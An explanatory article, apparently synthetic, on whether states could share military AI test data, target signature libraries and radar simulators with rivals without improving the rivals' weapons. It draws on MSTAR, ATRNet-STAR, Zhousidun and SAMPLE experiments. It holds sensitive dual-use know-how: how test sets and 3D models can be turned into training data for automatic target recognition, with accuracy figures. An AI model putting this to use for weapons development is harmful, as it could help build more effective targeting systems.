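# Military AI test data, target signature libraries and simulators as training material

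## What military AI tests consist of and why sharing them is disputed

Armed forces test artificial intelligence with sensor recordings, catalogues of what targets look like, collections of difficult cases and simulators. Developers use much the same material to build the systems. A state that gives its tests to a rival, hoping to make the rival's weapons less prone to error, may therefore also make those weapons more effective.

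In a hypothetical case, state A learns that state B's automatic target recognition (software that detects objects in sensor data and names their type) often mistakes city buses for mobile missile launchers, because both are long and boxy and look alike from above at low resolution. In a crisis, B might fire on a bus full of people, or conclude from a busy bus depot that A is preparing to launch. A has a test set that would expose the fault, made up of several thousand overhead images, each correctly labelled "bus" or "launcher". If A shares it, B can measure the error and fix it. But the images show A's own launchers, so B could also use them to train its software to recognize those launchers.

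### What a test uses

Testing means running a system under chosen conditions and measuring what it does. Assurance is the broader work of gathering enough evidence, from tests and other analysis, to justify confidence that the system will do what its users intend and avoid what they do not. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the main official American rules for testing AI under realistic conditions of use. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice for teams that test a system while engineers are still building it. The Department of Defense (2025) has since added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems.

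The Department of Defense explains in its guidebook on AI why AI needs a great deal of test material. Engineers can test an aircraft at a limited number of speeds and altitudes and infer what happens in between, because its behaviour changes smoothly except at known places, such as near the speed of sound. They can't rely on such inferences for machine-learning software, which derives its rules from examples, because a small change in the input can flip the output and failures may be scattered across the whole range of conditions.

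A test artifact is anything that people produce in order to test an AI system. The main kinds are these:

- A labelled dataset is a set of sensor recordings, each with the correct answer attached. Testers run the recordings through the system and count how often its answers agree with the labels.
- A signature library is an organised store of target signatures, measured or modelled. A target signature is the characteristic way an object appears to a given sensor: its radar return, heat pattern, sound or radio emissions. Testers use the library to check that a system recognises the objects it ought to know, and to put realistic versions of them into simulated scenes.
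- Edge cases are rare or difficult situations that testers pick because systems tend to fail in them. They bring out the bad behaviour that an average score hides.
- A simulator imitates the sensors, the surroundings and the opposing forces, so that testers can run situations too dangerous or too numerous to stage. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, credits the Joint Simulation Environment with making adequate tests of the F-35 fighter possible, since it could present realistic scenarios with dense threats.
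- Metrics are the formulas that turn individual outcomes into scores.
- Test software runs the tests, computes the scores and keeps the records that let someone else repeat them. CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, supplies such tools through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme.
- Procedures set out which conditions to test, how many times, and what counts as a pass.
- Results are the scores and the records of individual failures. Commanders use them to decide where they can rely on a system, and developers to decide what to fix.

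The same software can score well or badly depending on the metric. Suppose B's software scans an area with 10 launchers and 10,000 buses, finds 9 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the buses. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 99 percent. Its recall, the share of real launchers that it finds, is 90 percent. But 100 of its 109 alarms are for buses, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 8 percent. The Department of Defense gives a hypothetical example in which a contractor's reward depends only on how many attacks a chemical-agent detector catches. Training then penalizes missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the device unusable.

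### How systems learn, and why developers keep test data apart

Developers usually build recognition software through supervised learning. They start with a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, hundreds of millions in some computer-vision models. A training program feeds the function a labelled image, compares its output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The program goes through the whole collection of images many times, until the errors stop shrinking. A formula called the objective function measures the error, and training uses no other measure of a good answer.

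Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which a system has to make a series of choices and nobody can specify the right choice at each step. The system acts in an environment, often a simulator, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, sometimes only at the end of the task. Over many runs it learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it may meet. The Department of Defense lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning.

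Testing and training hardly differ in reinforcement learning, where a system acts, sees the result and learns from a reward. The US Department of Defense calls the reward function the natural metric for such a system, reasoning that any better metric would also make a better reward. A test simulator with a scoring rule therefore amounts to a reinforcement-learning environment. The Department excludes reinforcement learning from its 2024 test manual until test procedures for it mature.

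In supervised learning, developers separate training data from test data. A system can score well on its training images by learning incidental details in them. If every launcher in the collection stood on gravel, the software may have learned to recognise gravel. Developers detect this problem, called overfitting, by testing the system on data they kept out of training.

Developers usually set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense. With 10,000 images, a developer might keep 2,000 for the test set and use the other 8,000 for training. The developer often then splits the 8,000 into, say, five parts, trains the model on four, checks it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once as the check. When further adjustments no longer improve the results, the developer trains the model once more on all 8,000 images and only then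 tests it on the 2,000.

The Department of Defense's manual goes further. Developers and testers may both hold the ordinary test set, but testers also keep an independent test set that has no recordings in common with the rest of the data and "will not be shared with the developers".

Keeping test images out of training is only good practice, and nothing about the data prevents developers from breaking the rule. The 2,000 test images came from the same collection as the other 8,000 and have the same format and kind of labels. Good practice also requires the two portions to be statistically similar. A developer who trains on the test set can no longer use it to measure performance reliably, but may well get a better system. This is a bad choice for a team that has to prove its own product works. B may benefit greatly from training on the test data it has just received from A, because it can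 still test its system on its own data.

Test data are also at least as good in quality as training data. In the guidebook, the Department of Defense lists the same checks for training, validation and test data: correct labels, enough quantity and variety, coverage of the mission, and no tampering. An independent test set must contain both familiar and new kinds of examples to show whether the system copes with changed conditions, and this variety, if anything, makes it more useful to train on.

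### The argument over sharing

The case for sharing starts with accidents that would hurt both sides. If B's software mistakes a bus for a target and B fires, A loses civilians and B may end up in a war it did not choose. If B mistakes a bus depot for a launch site, both sides are in danger because B may believe A is about to strike. Neither can easily prevent these mistakes alone, because A has the pictures that show the fault and B has the software.

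The argument against sharing is that the same pictures are a capability input, meaning they help their holder build a better-performing system. In the earlier scan of 10 launchers and 10,000 buses, if training on A's images cut B's wrong flags from 1 percent of the buses to 0.1 percent, the alarms would fall from 109 to 19, and nearly half of them would be real. Ninety fewer buses would be at risk, and B would waste ninety fewer missiles. Both effects come from the same improvement in the software, so A cannot share the images to protect the buses without also making B's weapons more effective.

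A worse problem for A is that mobile launchers survive partly because they are hard to find and to tell from other traffic, so A's deterrent may depend on some of the confusion that A is considering clearing up. A state that leads in a technology has a more general version of this worry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the risk of improving a rival's capabilities relative to one's own.

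B also has reason to distrust data from A. The Department of Defense tells its own testers to look for data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training or test data in a way that developers may overlook. If A included a few hundred pictures of launchers labeled "bus", a system that B trained on them might mistake A's launchers for buses.

Rivals have nonetheless shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the designs were simple enough to explain without compromising weapon secrets. "Keep Your Enemies Safer", a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States has and has not shared nuclear safety and security technology with other nuclear powers, including rivals.

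Ding argues that a shared interest in avoiding accidents is not enough. A simple device can be shared with little more than a description, but a complicated one depends on know-how that engineers pass on by working together. The two sides therefore need regular technical exchange and the trust that grows out of it. That exchange can also expose sensitive details of their weapons.

That condition now looks hard for the United States and China to meet. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, reports that strategic competition has derailed the two countries' official engagement on nuclear security. Experts still hold meetings, including one outside Beijing in July 2026.

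Test data fit this precedent badly. Sharing them carries a higher risk of strengthening the recipient, because a labelled dataset can make recognition software more accurate, whereas a lock on a warhead does not improve the missile's accuracy. The obstacle that Ding identifies is also low for datasets. They are easier to hand over than a complicated lock, since B's engineers already know how to train on labelled images without help from A's.

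Experts who have dealt directly with military AI testing have asked governments to share less than their test data. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts worked on for nearly two years in unofficial talks. Its 22 practices include exchanging lessons learned between governments, including on test standards, and publishing aspects of their test processes, but the summary does not propose exchanging datasets. It also advises that test data come from conditions as close as possible to those of real operations, which would make the data very valuable to a rival.

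Sharing between allies is different because making the ally more capable is part of the purpose, as when Ukraine lets partners' developers train on its battlefield data. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, proposed that the United States use its existing bilateral test agreements with eleven friendly countries to test AI in one another's facilities for a fee, and to learn how willing those countries are to exchange the data the tests need. Even so, Stanley-Lockman lists the sensitivity of data exchanges among the difficulties. If allies hesitate to share this data, a proposal to share it with an enemy needs to state precisely what the enemy would gain.

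### Can a rival train on it, and would that add much?

People on both sides of the argument tend to confuse whether a rival could train on an artifact with whether the training would make much difference.

Whether B can train on an artifact depends on what it contains. A labelled dataset contains recordings and correct answers, which are all the data supervised learning needs. A simulator with a scoring rule provides the environment and reward that reinforcement learning needs. A written procedure provides none of these, but it may still help B's engineers. A table of results may help them too. If it shows that systems fail mostly on launchers under netting, the engineers know what to photograph next, though they would still have to get the photographs.

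How much the training would add depends on B as well. Write D for the data that B already has and T for the artifact, and let P stand for how well the best system that B can build from given data performs in real operations. The marginal training value of T to B is then

P(D and T together) − P(D).

Ordinary pictures of buses are plentiful, so ten thousand more would probably barely change P. Radar images of A's launchers under camouflage nets are scarce outside A, so a few hundred might raise P a good deal. A file that adds almost nothing for a state with two hundred satellites can be worth a lot to a state with two. A seldom knows what is in D, so it has to base its decision on a guess, and a cautious A will guess that B has little.

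What A would have to send depends on why B's software fails on buses. B may have plenty of bus pictures and not know that its software fails on them. In that case A need only send enough to reveal the fault, and B can fix it using its own pictures. But if the software fails because B has never had good images of A's launchers, B would need those images to fix it, and they are what A least wants to send.

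## How a labelled test set becomes training data

Labelled test images need little conversion before they can be used for training. If A sends B 2,000 overhead images labelled "bus" or "launcher", B's engineers can copy the files into the folder their training program reads and rerun the program.

Most of the public evidence on this step comes from two collections of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. SAR builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected as an aircraft, drone or satellite moves. The United States released MSTAR, a set of military vehicle images, in the 1990s. The National University of Defense Technology, which is part of China's armed forces, released ATRNet-STAR, a larger set of civilian vehicle images, in 2025.

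The Chinese user notes for ATRNet-STAR, *高地·慧眼 ATRNet数据集 STAR 1.0 使用说明* (2025), print one complete label for a 128-by-128-pixel picture. The label names the vehicle as a Changfeng Cheetah, a medium-sized SUV 4.8 metres long, and gives the corners of a box drawn around it. It also records the type of ground, the radar's frequency band and downward viewing angle, and the direction the vehicle faced. A tester needs these details to find out under which conditions a system fails, and a developer can use them to pick out the pictures its own collection lacks.

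An image is marked as test data only by the folder it is in. Two of the ATRNet-STAR dataset's standard experiments split the same 97,375 images differently. One trains on a random 70 percent, and the other trains on images of open ground and tests on images from a city, a factory and woodland. Most of the city images are therefore training data in the first experiment and test data in the second.

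### What can get in the way

Different names for the same vehicle are a small obstacle. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, used MSTAR to train a model that takes images and answers in words. They changed the label for one infantry fighting vehicle from "BMP2" to "BMP-2", because Wikipedia spells it that way and such models often learn from Wikipedia. They trained the model on a single graphics processor with only two passes through 3,112 images. Its best version named the vehicle correctly in 98 percent of 2,778 test images. The team picked that version by its score on those same images, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

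Coarse labels are harder to repair. If A has labelled every large vehicle "truck" and B needs to know which trucks carry missiles, somebody has to look at every picture again.

Converting files can also leave traces in the images. Ramirez and colleagues had to use a separate conversion program to produce their images of two vehicles, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, and their model made most of its errors on those two. They suspect that it learned to recognise marks left by image compression. The two vehicles also came from a different test site than most of the others, so the cause remains uncertain.

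Differences in sensor and viewpoint can reduce accuracy far more. In *ATRNet-STAR*, the paper that introduced the Chinese dataset, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten recognition programs under one condition and tested them under another. With forty vehicle types to choose from, random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

| Training images | Test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
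| Random 70 percent of the set | The other 30 percent | 96.4% |
| X-band radar | Ku-band radar | 89.2% |
| One polarization (orientation of the radio waves) | The other three | 84.6% |
| Radar looking down at 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Sandy and bare ground | City, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Vehicle seen from a 60° range of directions | All other directions | 29.0% |

Part of the drop comes from smaller training sets, because a program trained under one condition can use only some of the images. But the polarization test and the downward-angle test each used 24,361 training images, so the difference between 84.6 and 43.1 percent must come mainly from the change in the images.

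Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect of the downward angle more carefully by giving every network the same number of pictures, 230 of each vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 percent at that angle. Across all combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. If A photographed its launchers from a low-flying aircraft and B's satellites look almost straight down, B will gain much less than one would expect from the number of images.

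Shaya also tested a collection that covered most vehicles at the right angle but left out a few. The network recognised the missing vehicles in 9 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent when it had no pictures of any vehicle at that angle. It mostly mistook them for vehicles it had seen. Sharing an incomplete collection could therefore do harm. If A sent B good pictures of launchers but none of buses from the same angle, B's software might mislabel more buses as launchers than it did before. Shaya used radar images of civilian vehicles, so this is only a reasonable guess about other cases.

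Resolution is an obstacle mainly when the training pictures are coarser than the sensor's, because a developer can blur a sharp picture but can't recover detail that a coarse one never had. Developers can still use both kinds in one training run. Liu and colleagues pooled MSTAR, in which the radar separates points about 30 centimetres apart, with part of their own set, which resolves 12 to 15 centimetres. Their best program recognised the resulting fifty vehicle types with 85.2 percent accuracy. This doesn't show that either collection helped with the other, because no vehicle appears in both. The program may even have used the difference in sharpness to tell American pictures from Chinese ones.

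### How much the extra images add

Error usually falls as a training set grows, but each new image helps less than the one before. A common approximation is

error = a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training images. The constant a sets the general level of error and depends on the task and the software, while b determines how steeply the error falls as n grows.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested this formula at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained models on increasing portions of datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The formula fitted all four, with b usually between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most theoretical work had predicted 0.5 or 1. Better model designs lowered a but did not change b.

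In a hypothetical example, B has 1,000 images, its software misidentifies 12 percent of vehicles, and the exponent b is 0.35. A sends 2,000 test images, which triples B's collection. B's error falls to 12 × 3^(−0.35), or about 8.2 percent.

Another state has 100,000 images of the same kind, and the same curve gives it an error of about 2.39 percent. The same 2,000 images make its collection only 1.02 times as large. Since 1.02^(−0.35) is about 0.993, its error falls by about 0.7 percent of its value, to 2.38 percent. On 10,000 new images, B would make about 380 fewer mistakes, and the state with the larger collection would make one or two fewer.

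The example uses the steep end of the range Hestness and colleagues measured. With b at 0.07, tripling the collection would reduce B's error only from 12 to about 11.1 percent.

How much a test set improves the recipient's model therefore depends on its size relative to the recipient's own collection, if the data are of the same kind. At b = 0.35, halving the error takes about seven times as many images, or about 6,000 more for B and more than 600,000 more for the larger state. A could conclude that it risks little by sharing a dataset with a rival that already has plenty of data, and more by publishing it, because anyone with very little data could then download it.

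That conclusion holds only if the added data is of the same kind as the data the state already has. The formula counts every image as equally useful, and Hestness and colleagues made this roughly true by shuffling each dataset before dividing it. A state with 100,000 pictures of roads may have no pictures of A's launchers under camouflage nets. Its n for that target would then be close to zero, so the formula would tend to underestimate how much the state gains from A's pictures.

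The number of pictures in a test set can overstate its value as training data. Shaya notes that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so a network may learn little more from a thousand of them than from a few hundred. A picture's value also depends on the angle it was taken from. In Shaya's test at 45 degrees, a network trained only on pictures from 30 degrees scored 71 percent. Replacing half of those with pictures from 15 degrees lowered the score to 64 percent.

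Hestness and colleagues found that the curve of error against training data flattens at both ends. A model trained on very few examples can do little better than guess. As examples are added, the error eventually reaches a floor that more data can't lower, for instance because some pictures are too blurred for anyone to identify. The error levels off earlier if the model is too small for its data.

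For radar images, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by about the same number of percentage points each time they cut the training set by the same factor. This formula is slightly different, but it also means that each further image improves accuracy by less.

All these curves measure error on test images that resemble the training images, so they don't predict how a system will perform in a war, where the weather, the ground and the enemy's camouflage may all be new. MSTAR shows how much such changes can affect performance.

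### MSTAR

The US Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratory produced the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset in 1995 and 1996. An airborne radar imaged parked vehicles from all sides, in steps of about one degree. The public release contains 14,557 images, with the raw radar data and a record of the viewing angles. It also includes 100 larger images of ground without targets, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), a paper on improving radar recognition software.

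Most researchers use ten vehicle types from the dataset. Nine are Soviet designs, including the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, and the tenth is a bulldozer. These images therefore did not reveal the radar signature of any American weapon.

By convention, researchers train on 3,671 radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. A developer who trains on both sets nearly doubles the training data. In their survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) object that researchers know the test images in advance, so a high score is weak evidence of performance on unknown ones. They also counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the harder ones, which makes results difficult to compare.

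A more serious flaw is that the training and test pictures of a vehicle show much the same patch of ground, so a network can learn to recognise the patch. Researchers have known this since 2004. Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network, blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each picture, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle in 73 percent of cases, compared with 99 percent for whole pictures and 10 percent for guessing.

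MSTAR's own test images can't reveal the fault, because they contain the same clues as the training images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) makes this point and adds that a network that relies on the ground will be unreliable wherever the ground is different. This makes MSTAR worse training material for a recipient that wants a working weapon than its 99 percent scores suggest. But the vehicles are still useful for training. When Shaya blanked out the ground and kept the vehicle, accuracy was 98.5 percent, so a careful developer can remove most of the background and lose almost no accuracy on this test.

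Even so, Liu and colleagues report that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, and other researchers have made simulated copies of several of its vehicles. A government that releases a dataset has to expect people to train on it thirty years later, using methods nobody had thought of at the time, such as the language-vision model that Ramirez and colleagues built.

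### ATRNet-STAR

Liu and colleagues set out to replace MSTAR, which they considered outdated because networks scored almost perfectly on it and because its vehicles stood in the centre of the picture on clean grass. They placed vehicles in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sand and on bare soil, and shifted them off-centre in the picture. A drone carrying two radar antennas flew around the sites at heights of 120 to 400 metres, mostly at night.

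Eight people spent six months gathering the data, and 14 labellers and two inspectors worked on the labels for about four months. The whole project took nearly two years. A laboratory that downloads the result saves most of that effort, which can matter more to a small state than to one that already runs its own radar flights.

The published size of ATRNet-STAR is 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types, compared with MSTAR's 14,557 images of 10. Shaya points out that the ATRNet-STAR figure counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The tables that Liu and colleagues published support this, since they list 97,375 images in one system and 96,949 in the other, which add up to 194,324. ATRNet-STAR is therefore closer to seven times the size of MSTAR than thirteen.

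Even that may be generous, because the radar recorded each view in four polarizations. Only about 24,000 images use any one of them, while MSTAR has a single polarization. Four versions of the same view carry more information than one, but surely less than four separate views would. Putting the total image count into the learning-curve formula will therefore give too optimistic an answer.

Using several kinds of ground did not remove the background problem either. In the experiment with randomly chosen test images, Shaya's network identified 63 percent of vehicles after Shaya had removed them from the images, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. On new kinds of ground, the background lowered the network's accuracy from 31 percent with only the vehicle visible to 23 percent with the full image. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, but the 23 percent is within the range of 13 to 34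 percent that Liu and colleagues published for similar networks.

The best scores in the random experiment, around 96 percent, are a poor guide to performance in the field. A random split can put neighbouring views of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets, so a network is tested on pictures that closely resemble those it was trained on. The 33.6 percent that the best program reached on unfamiliar ground is a better guide for a military user.

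Releasing a dataset publicly can help a rival's researchers as well as one's own. Liu and colleagues combined MSTAR's images with theirs, modelled their classification of military vehicles on MSTAR's, and placed a geometric reference object at their sites as MSTAR's makers had done. They also learned from MSTAR's mistakes, which other researchers had described publicly. The benefit went both ways. Shaya, who works in Arizona, tested the Chinese data, and Liu and colleagues report that pre-training on it helps networks recognise vehicles and aircraft in other collections.

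Published research can't show whether MSTAR improved any weapon that China or anyone else has fielded. The published experiments run on laboratory computers, and armed forces don't publish what they trained their own systems on. Chinese engineers might have made a similar dataset earlier if the United States had released nothing, or they might already have had a secret one. In the formula for marginal training value, outsiders know the artifact T but not the recipient's own data D or how well its systems perform in operations, and they can't learn either by counting papers that use MSTAR.

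ATRNet-STAR leaves the same question open. All its vehicles are civilian, so it can't directly train a network to recognise a tank, but it could train one to recognise a bus, which B's software in the running example needs to do.

### Zhousidun

In August 2023 researchers at the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found a dataset called *Zhousidun* on Roboflow, a website where people share image collections and train models on them. The name means "Zeus's shield" and is a Chinese colloquial term for Aegis, the American naval combat system. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the dataset's 608 images show American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, and that others show warships of allies such as Japan and South Korea. Someone had drawn boxes around the radars and vertical missile launchers, whereas the public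 datasets the team had reviewed usually mark whole ships.

The pictures were not secret. The Berkeley team found that most of the angled photographs came from news media and military websites, and the satellite pictures were low-quality screenshots from Google Earth. The dataset added bounding boxes, which probably took one person a few days to draw on the 608 images. A state that could collect the same photographs would save little work by obtaining the dataset.

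Gupta and colleagues used this collection to estimate what a rival could do with it. They argue that the best detection software is public and that no state is likely to have anything much better, so a system's capability increasingly depends on its training data. They chose YOLOv8, a widely used public program that finds objects in pictures and is fast enough to run on a small drone. They trained it on 557 of the images and kept the other 51 for testing, using the split that came with the dataset.

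The team scored the detector by mean average precision, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The detector scored 0.926 on the 51 test images, which the team calls quite good for many targeting purposes.

A harder test used pictures of an Arleigh Burke destroyer at sea, rendered from all around and above using a computer model built for the test.

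| Test images | Mean average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All views of the computer model | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Views from an angle | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Views from nearly overhead, as from a satellite | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

In overhead views, the detector missed more than four out of five radars and launchers, but it was usually right when it reported one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that militaries would be unlikely to field it. Some of the drop may come from the artificial look of the test pictures, since the detector had trained only on photographs. The team had no real drone pictures of the ships to check this.

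They also argue that adding a small number of real images from the right viewpoint could make this weak detector powerful, but they did not test this. The learning curve makes the idea plausible, because a developer with almost no suitable overhead images gains most from the first few hundred. If they are right, a rival that has already collected poor data from the internet could gain a lot from a small, realistic test set.

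It is not publicly known who made *Zhousidun* or why. The account name suggests a link to ShanghaiTech University, and Gupta and colleagues think the dataset was probably published by accident. They say its creator could be a university researcher trying out ship detection, a navy computer scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress a defence employer. The boxes don't reveal the purpose either, because a detector trained on them could guide a weapon to a ship's radar or simply distinguish destroyers from other ships by the equipment they carry.

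## Target signature libraries and the synthetic images made from them

Developers can make training images from a 3D computer model, just as the Berkeley team made test images of a destroyer. A good library entry describes an object in enough detail to make such images for radar and other sensors, so a rival that receives one entry may be able to produce thousands of labelled images from it.

### What an entry contains

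What an entry records depends on the sensor:

- A radar entry records how strongly an object reflects radio waves in each direction. Two metal plates that meet at a right angle, such as a launcher's flat bed and the back of its cab, can send a bright echo straight back to the radar. Turning the vehicle a few degrees can dim that echo and brighten another, so one vehicle may need hundreds of views.
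- An infrared entry records how warm each surface looks. The pattern changes with the weather, the time of day and how long the engine has been running.
- A sound entry records the tones of the engine, exhaust and tracks, which rise and fall with speed.
- A radio entry records a transmitter's frequency, the length of its pulses and the time between them. It can be as short as one row in a table.

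Radio entries need no conversion. A receiver on an aircraft can identify a transmitter by comparing an incoming pulse with the table, without any machine learning, so B could use such entries as soon as it had loaded them. Recognising vehicles in radar images, by contrast, usually requires training a model.

Engineers can create a signature library entry by measuring the real object with a sensor, or by computing its signature from a 3D model, a list of surface materials and the properties of the sensor. A measured entry includes the effects of dents, mud and the real ground, but only for the angles and conditions that were measured. A computed entry can cover any angle, but its accuracy is limited by the 3D model and the physics in the software.

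### One library for tests and weapons

The US military counts signatures as "intelligence mission data". The Department of Defense directive *Management of Intelligence Mission Data (IMD) in DoD Acquisition* (2013, last changed in 2017) defines this as intelligence for programming military systems "in development, testing, operations, and sustainment". It also includes maps and imagery, lists of foreign units, assessments of how well foreign equipment performs, and a database of radio emissions from hostile, neutral, friendly and commercial transmitters.

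The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the signature programme, which gives users at each classification level a single access point to all the Department of Defense's signatures, so the engineers who build a weapon and the crews who operate it draw on the same data as the testers. DOT&E must consider whether the data are adequate when it judges how well a system works. In the directive's 2008 predecessor, the department listed targeting, combat identification, the tracking of friendly forces and smart munitions among the uses of signatures.

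Testers can keep an independent set of images that developers never see, but the directive makes no such separation for signatures. If the United States opened its library to a rival for testing, it would be opening the library its own weapons use. The rival would get the entries and could also see which ones are missing or poor, and so work out which objects American systems can't recognise.

The United States could instead share copies of a few entries. The directive requires any release to follow the national rules on disclosing classified military information to foreigners. The benefit to a rival would depend on what it could make from those entries.

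### From a 3D model to a trained classifier

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, turned 3D vehicle models into synthetic radar images with funding from the French defence ministry. They took a 3D model of each of the ten standard MSTAR vehicles from the internet and gave the surfaces generic material properties. Their simulator, Salsa, traced radar rays as they bounced off the vehicle and the ground, and added up the echoes to form an image.

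The simulator made images of each vehicle at three downward angles and at every half degree around it, which gave 3 × 720 = 2,160 images per vehicle and 21,600 in all. This took about 7 minutes on one graphics card. Nobody had to label the images, because each was made from a known vehicle model.

During training, the software randomly changed each image's sharpness, background, noise and the position of the vehicle. It made new changes in each of 300 passes through the 21,600 images, so a network trained on about 6.5 million versions of them. The networks recognised 86 percent of the real MSTAR test images without having trained on any real radar images.

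A developer with 2,000 pictures of a launcher can shift them, blur them or add noise, but can't use these edits to show the launcher from a new side or from a higher radar position. Networks do badly at angles far from those they trained on, as Shaya found. A developer with a 3D model of the launcher can compute the missing views.

The same 3D model can also be used to make images for other sensors. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, a paper on an American radar dataset, proposes using Blender, a free 3D graphics program, to produce camera pictures from the dataset's vehicle models. A state that shares a 3D model for testing radar software may therefore also help the recipient train software for drone cameras.

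As with MSTAR, a network can learn less from these images than you would expect from their number, and any mistake in a vehicle's 3D model appears in all 2,160 images of it. The practical value of the images depends on how well networks trained on them recognise real vehicles.

### The SAMPLE experiments

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 so that researchers could study the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a system trained on simulated data is used on real data. The public part contains 1,345 pairs of radar images of ten kinds of vehicle. Each pair has a real image from the MSTAR programme and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle.

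The makers adjusted their 3D models to match photographs and notes from the original radar flights. The radar waves were about 3 centimetres long, so even a small hatch in the wrong position could change the echo. Some differences remained. The simulated ground was flat and empty, the model vehicles had no dents or dirt, and the software approximated the physics because an exact calculation would have taken too long.

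*Soft Segmented Randomization* trained eight networks only on SAMPLE's synthetic images, and they recognised 36 to 79 percent of the real ones. Networks trained on real MSTAR images are almost always right, so the gap was roughly 20 to 60 percentage points even with carefully matched target models.

Much of the loss came from the background, because networks can rely on the smooth simulated ground just as they do on MSTAR's real ground. Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled*, reduced the differences between simulated and real images by removing some of the graininess of radar images, using fewer brightness levels and transferring background texture. Later researchers mostly varied the training images instead, so that the network had to rely on features that stayed the same.

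Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) combined several such methods. They added random noise to the images, switched off random parts of the network during training, and trained the network to make slightly less confident predictions. Together these steps raised average accuracy from 64 to 91 percent, and averaging the predictions of several networks raised it to almost 95 percent.

*Soft Segmented Randomization* describes a method that randomly changes the brightness and graininess of the background while leaving the strongest echoes from the vehicle mostly intact. It raised the eight networks' scores to between 87.5 and 94.7 percent. They scored about the same, between 88 and 94 percent, when the researchers pasted the real vehicles onto pictures of other real ground, but for that test the networks had trained on computed images from the same downward angles.

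### What happens when the models don't match

A state can seldom model a rival's vehicles as closely as SAMPLE's makers modeled theirs. They knew which individual vehicles the radar had imaged and how each was positioned. They also shifted the real images to line up with the computed ones, which is impossible before the vehicle has been identified.

In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux repeated the experiment with 3D models from the internet. One truck model was 40 centimetres too long. The T-72 tank model lacked a fuel drum, and its turret pointed in a different direction from the real tank's. The combination of methods that had scored 91 percent on SAMPLE scored 20 percent with these models, or 31 percent when the researchers also shifted the training images at random.

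The team then reached 75 percent with the same computed images and a better training method, which suggests that poor simulation was not the only cause of the earlier result. The method combined random changes to the images with adversarial training, which adds small changes calculated to mislead the network as much as possible. The researchers and their colleagues have since improved the simulation too.

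| Training on images computed from internet models | Accuracy on real MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| Best method from the SAMPLE experiments (2022) | 20–31% |
| Random changes and adversarial training (2022) | 75% |
| Improved training method, older simulator (2025) | 80.6% |
| Improved training method, Salsa simulator (2025) | 86.4% |
| Both simulators together (2025) | 87.9% |
| Salsa with varied ground surfaces (2026) | 87% |

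The 2025 figures come from *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025). The two simulators used the same 3D models and materials, so the difference of almost six points between them came from how they calculated the echoes.

In 2026, Camus and colleagues tested how much the simulated ground affects accuracy. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, and accuracy was 78 percent when the simulator ignored this. It was 79 percent with flat ground and between 82 and 86 percent with rough ground. Computing each vehicle on many surfaces brought the total to 648,000 images and took less than four hours, so B could try many kinds of ground if it didn't know where A's launchers would be.

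The best of these results is still about 11 points below those of networks trained on real MSTAR images. The comparison is slightly biased against simulation, because MSTAR's training and test images share vehicles and patches of ground, an advantage B would not have in a war.

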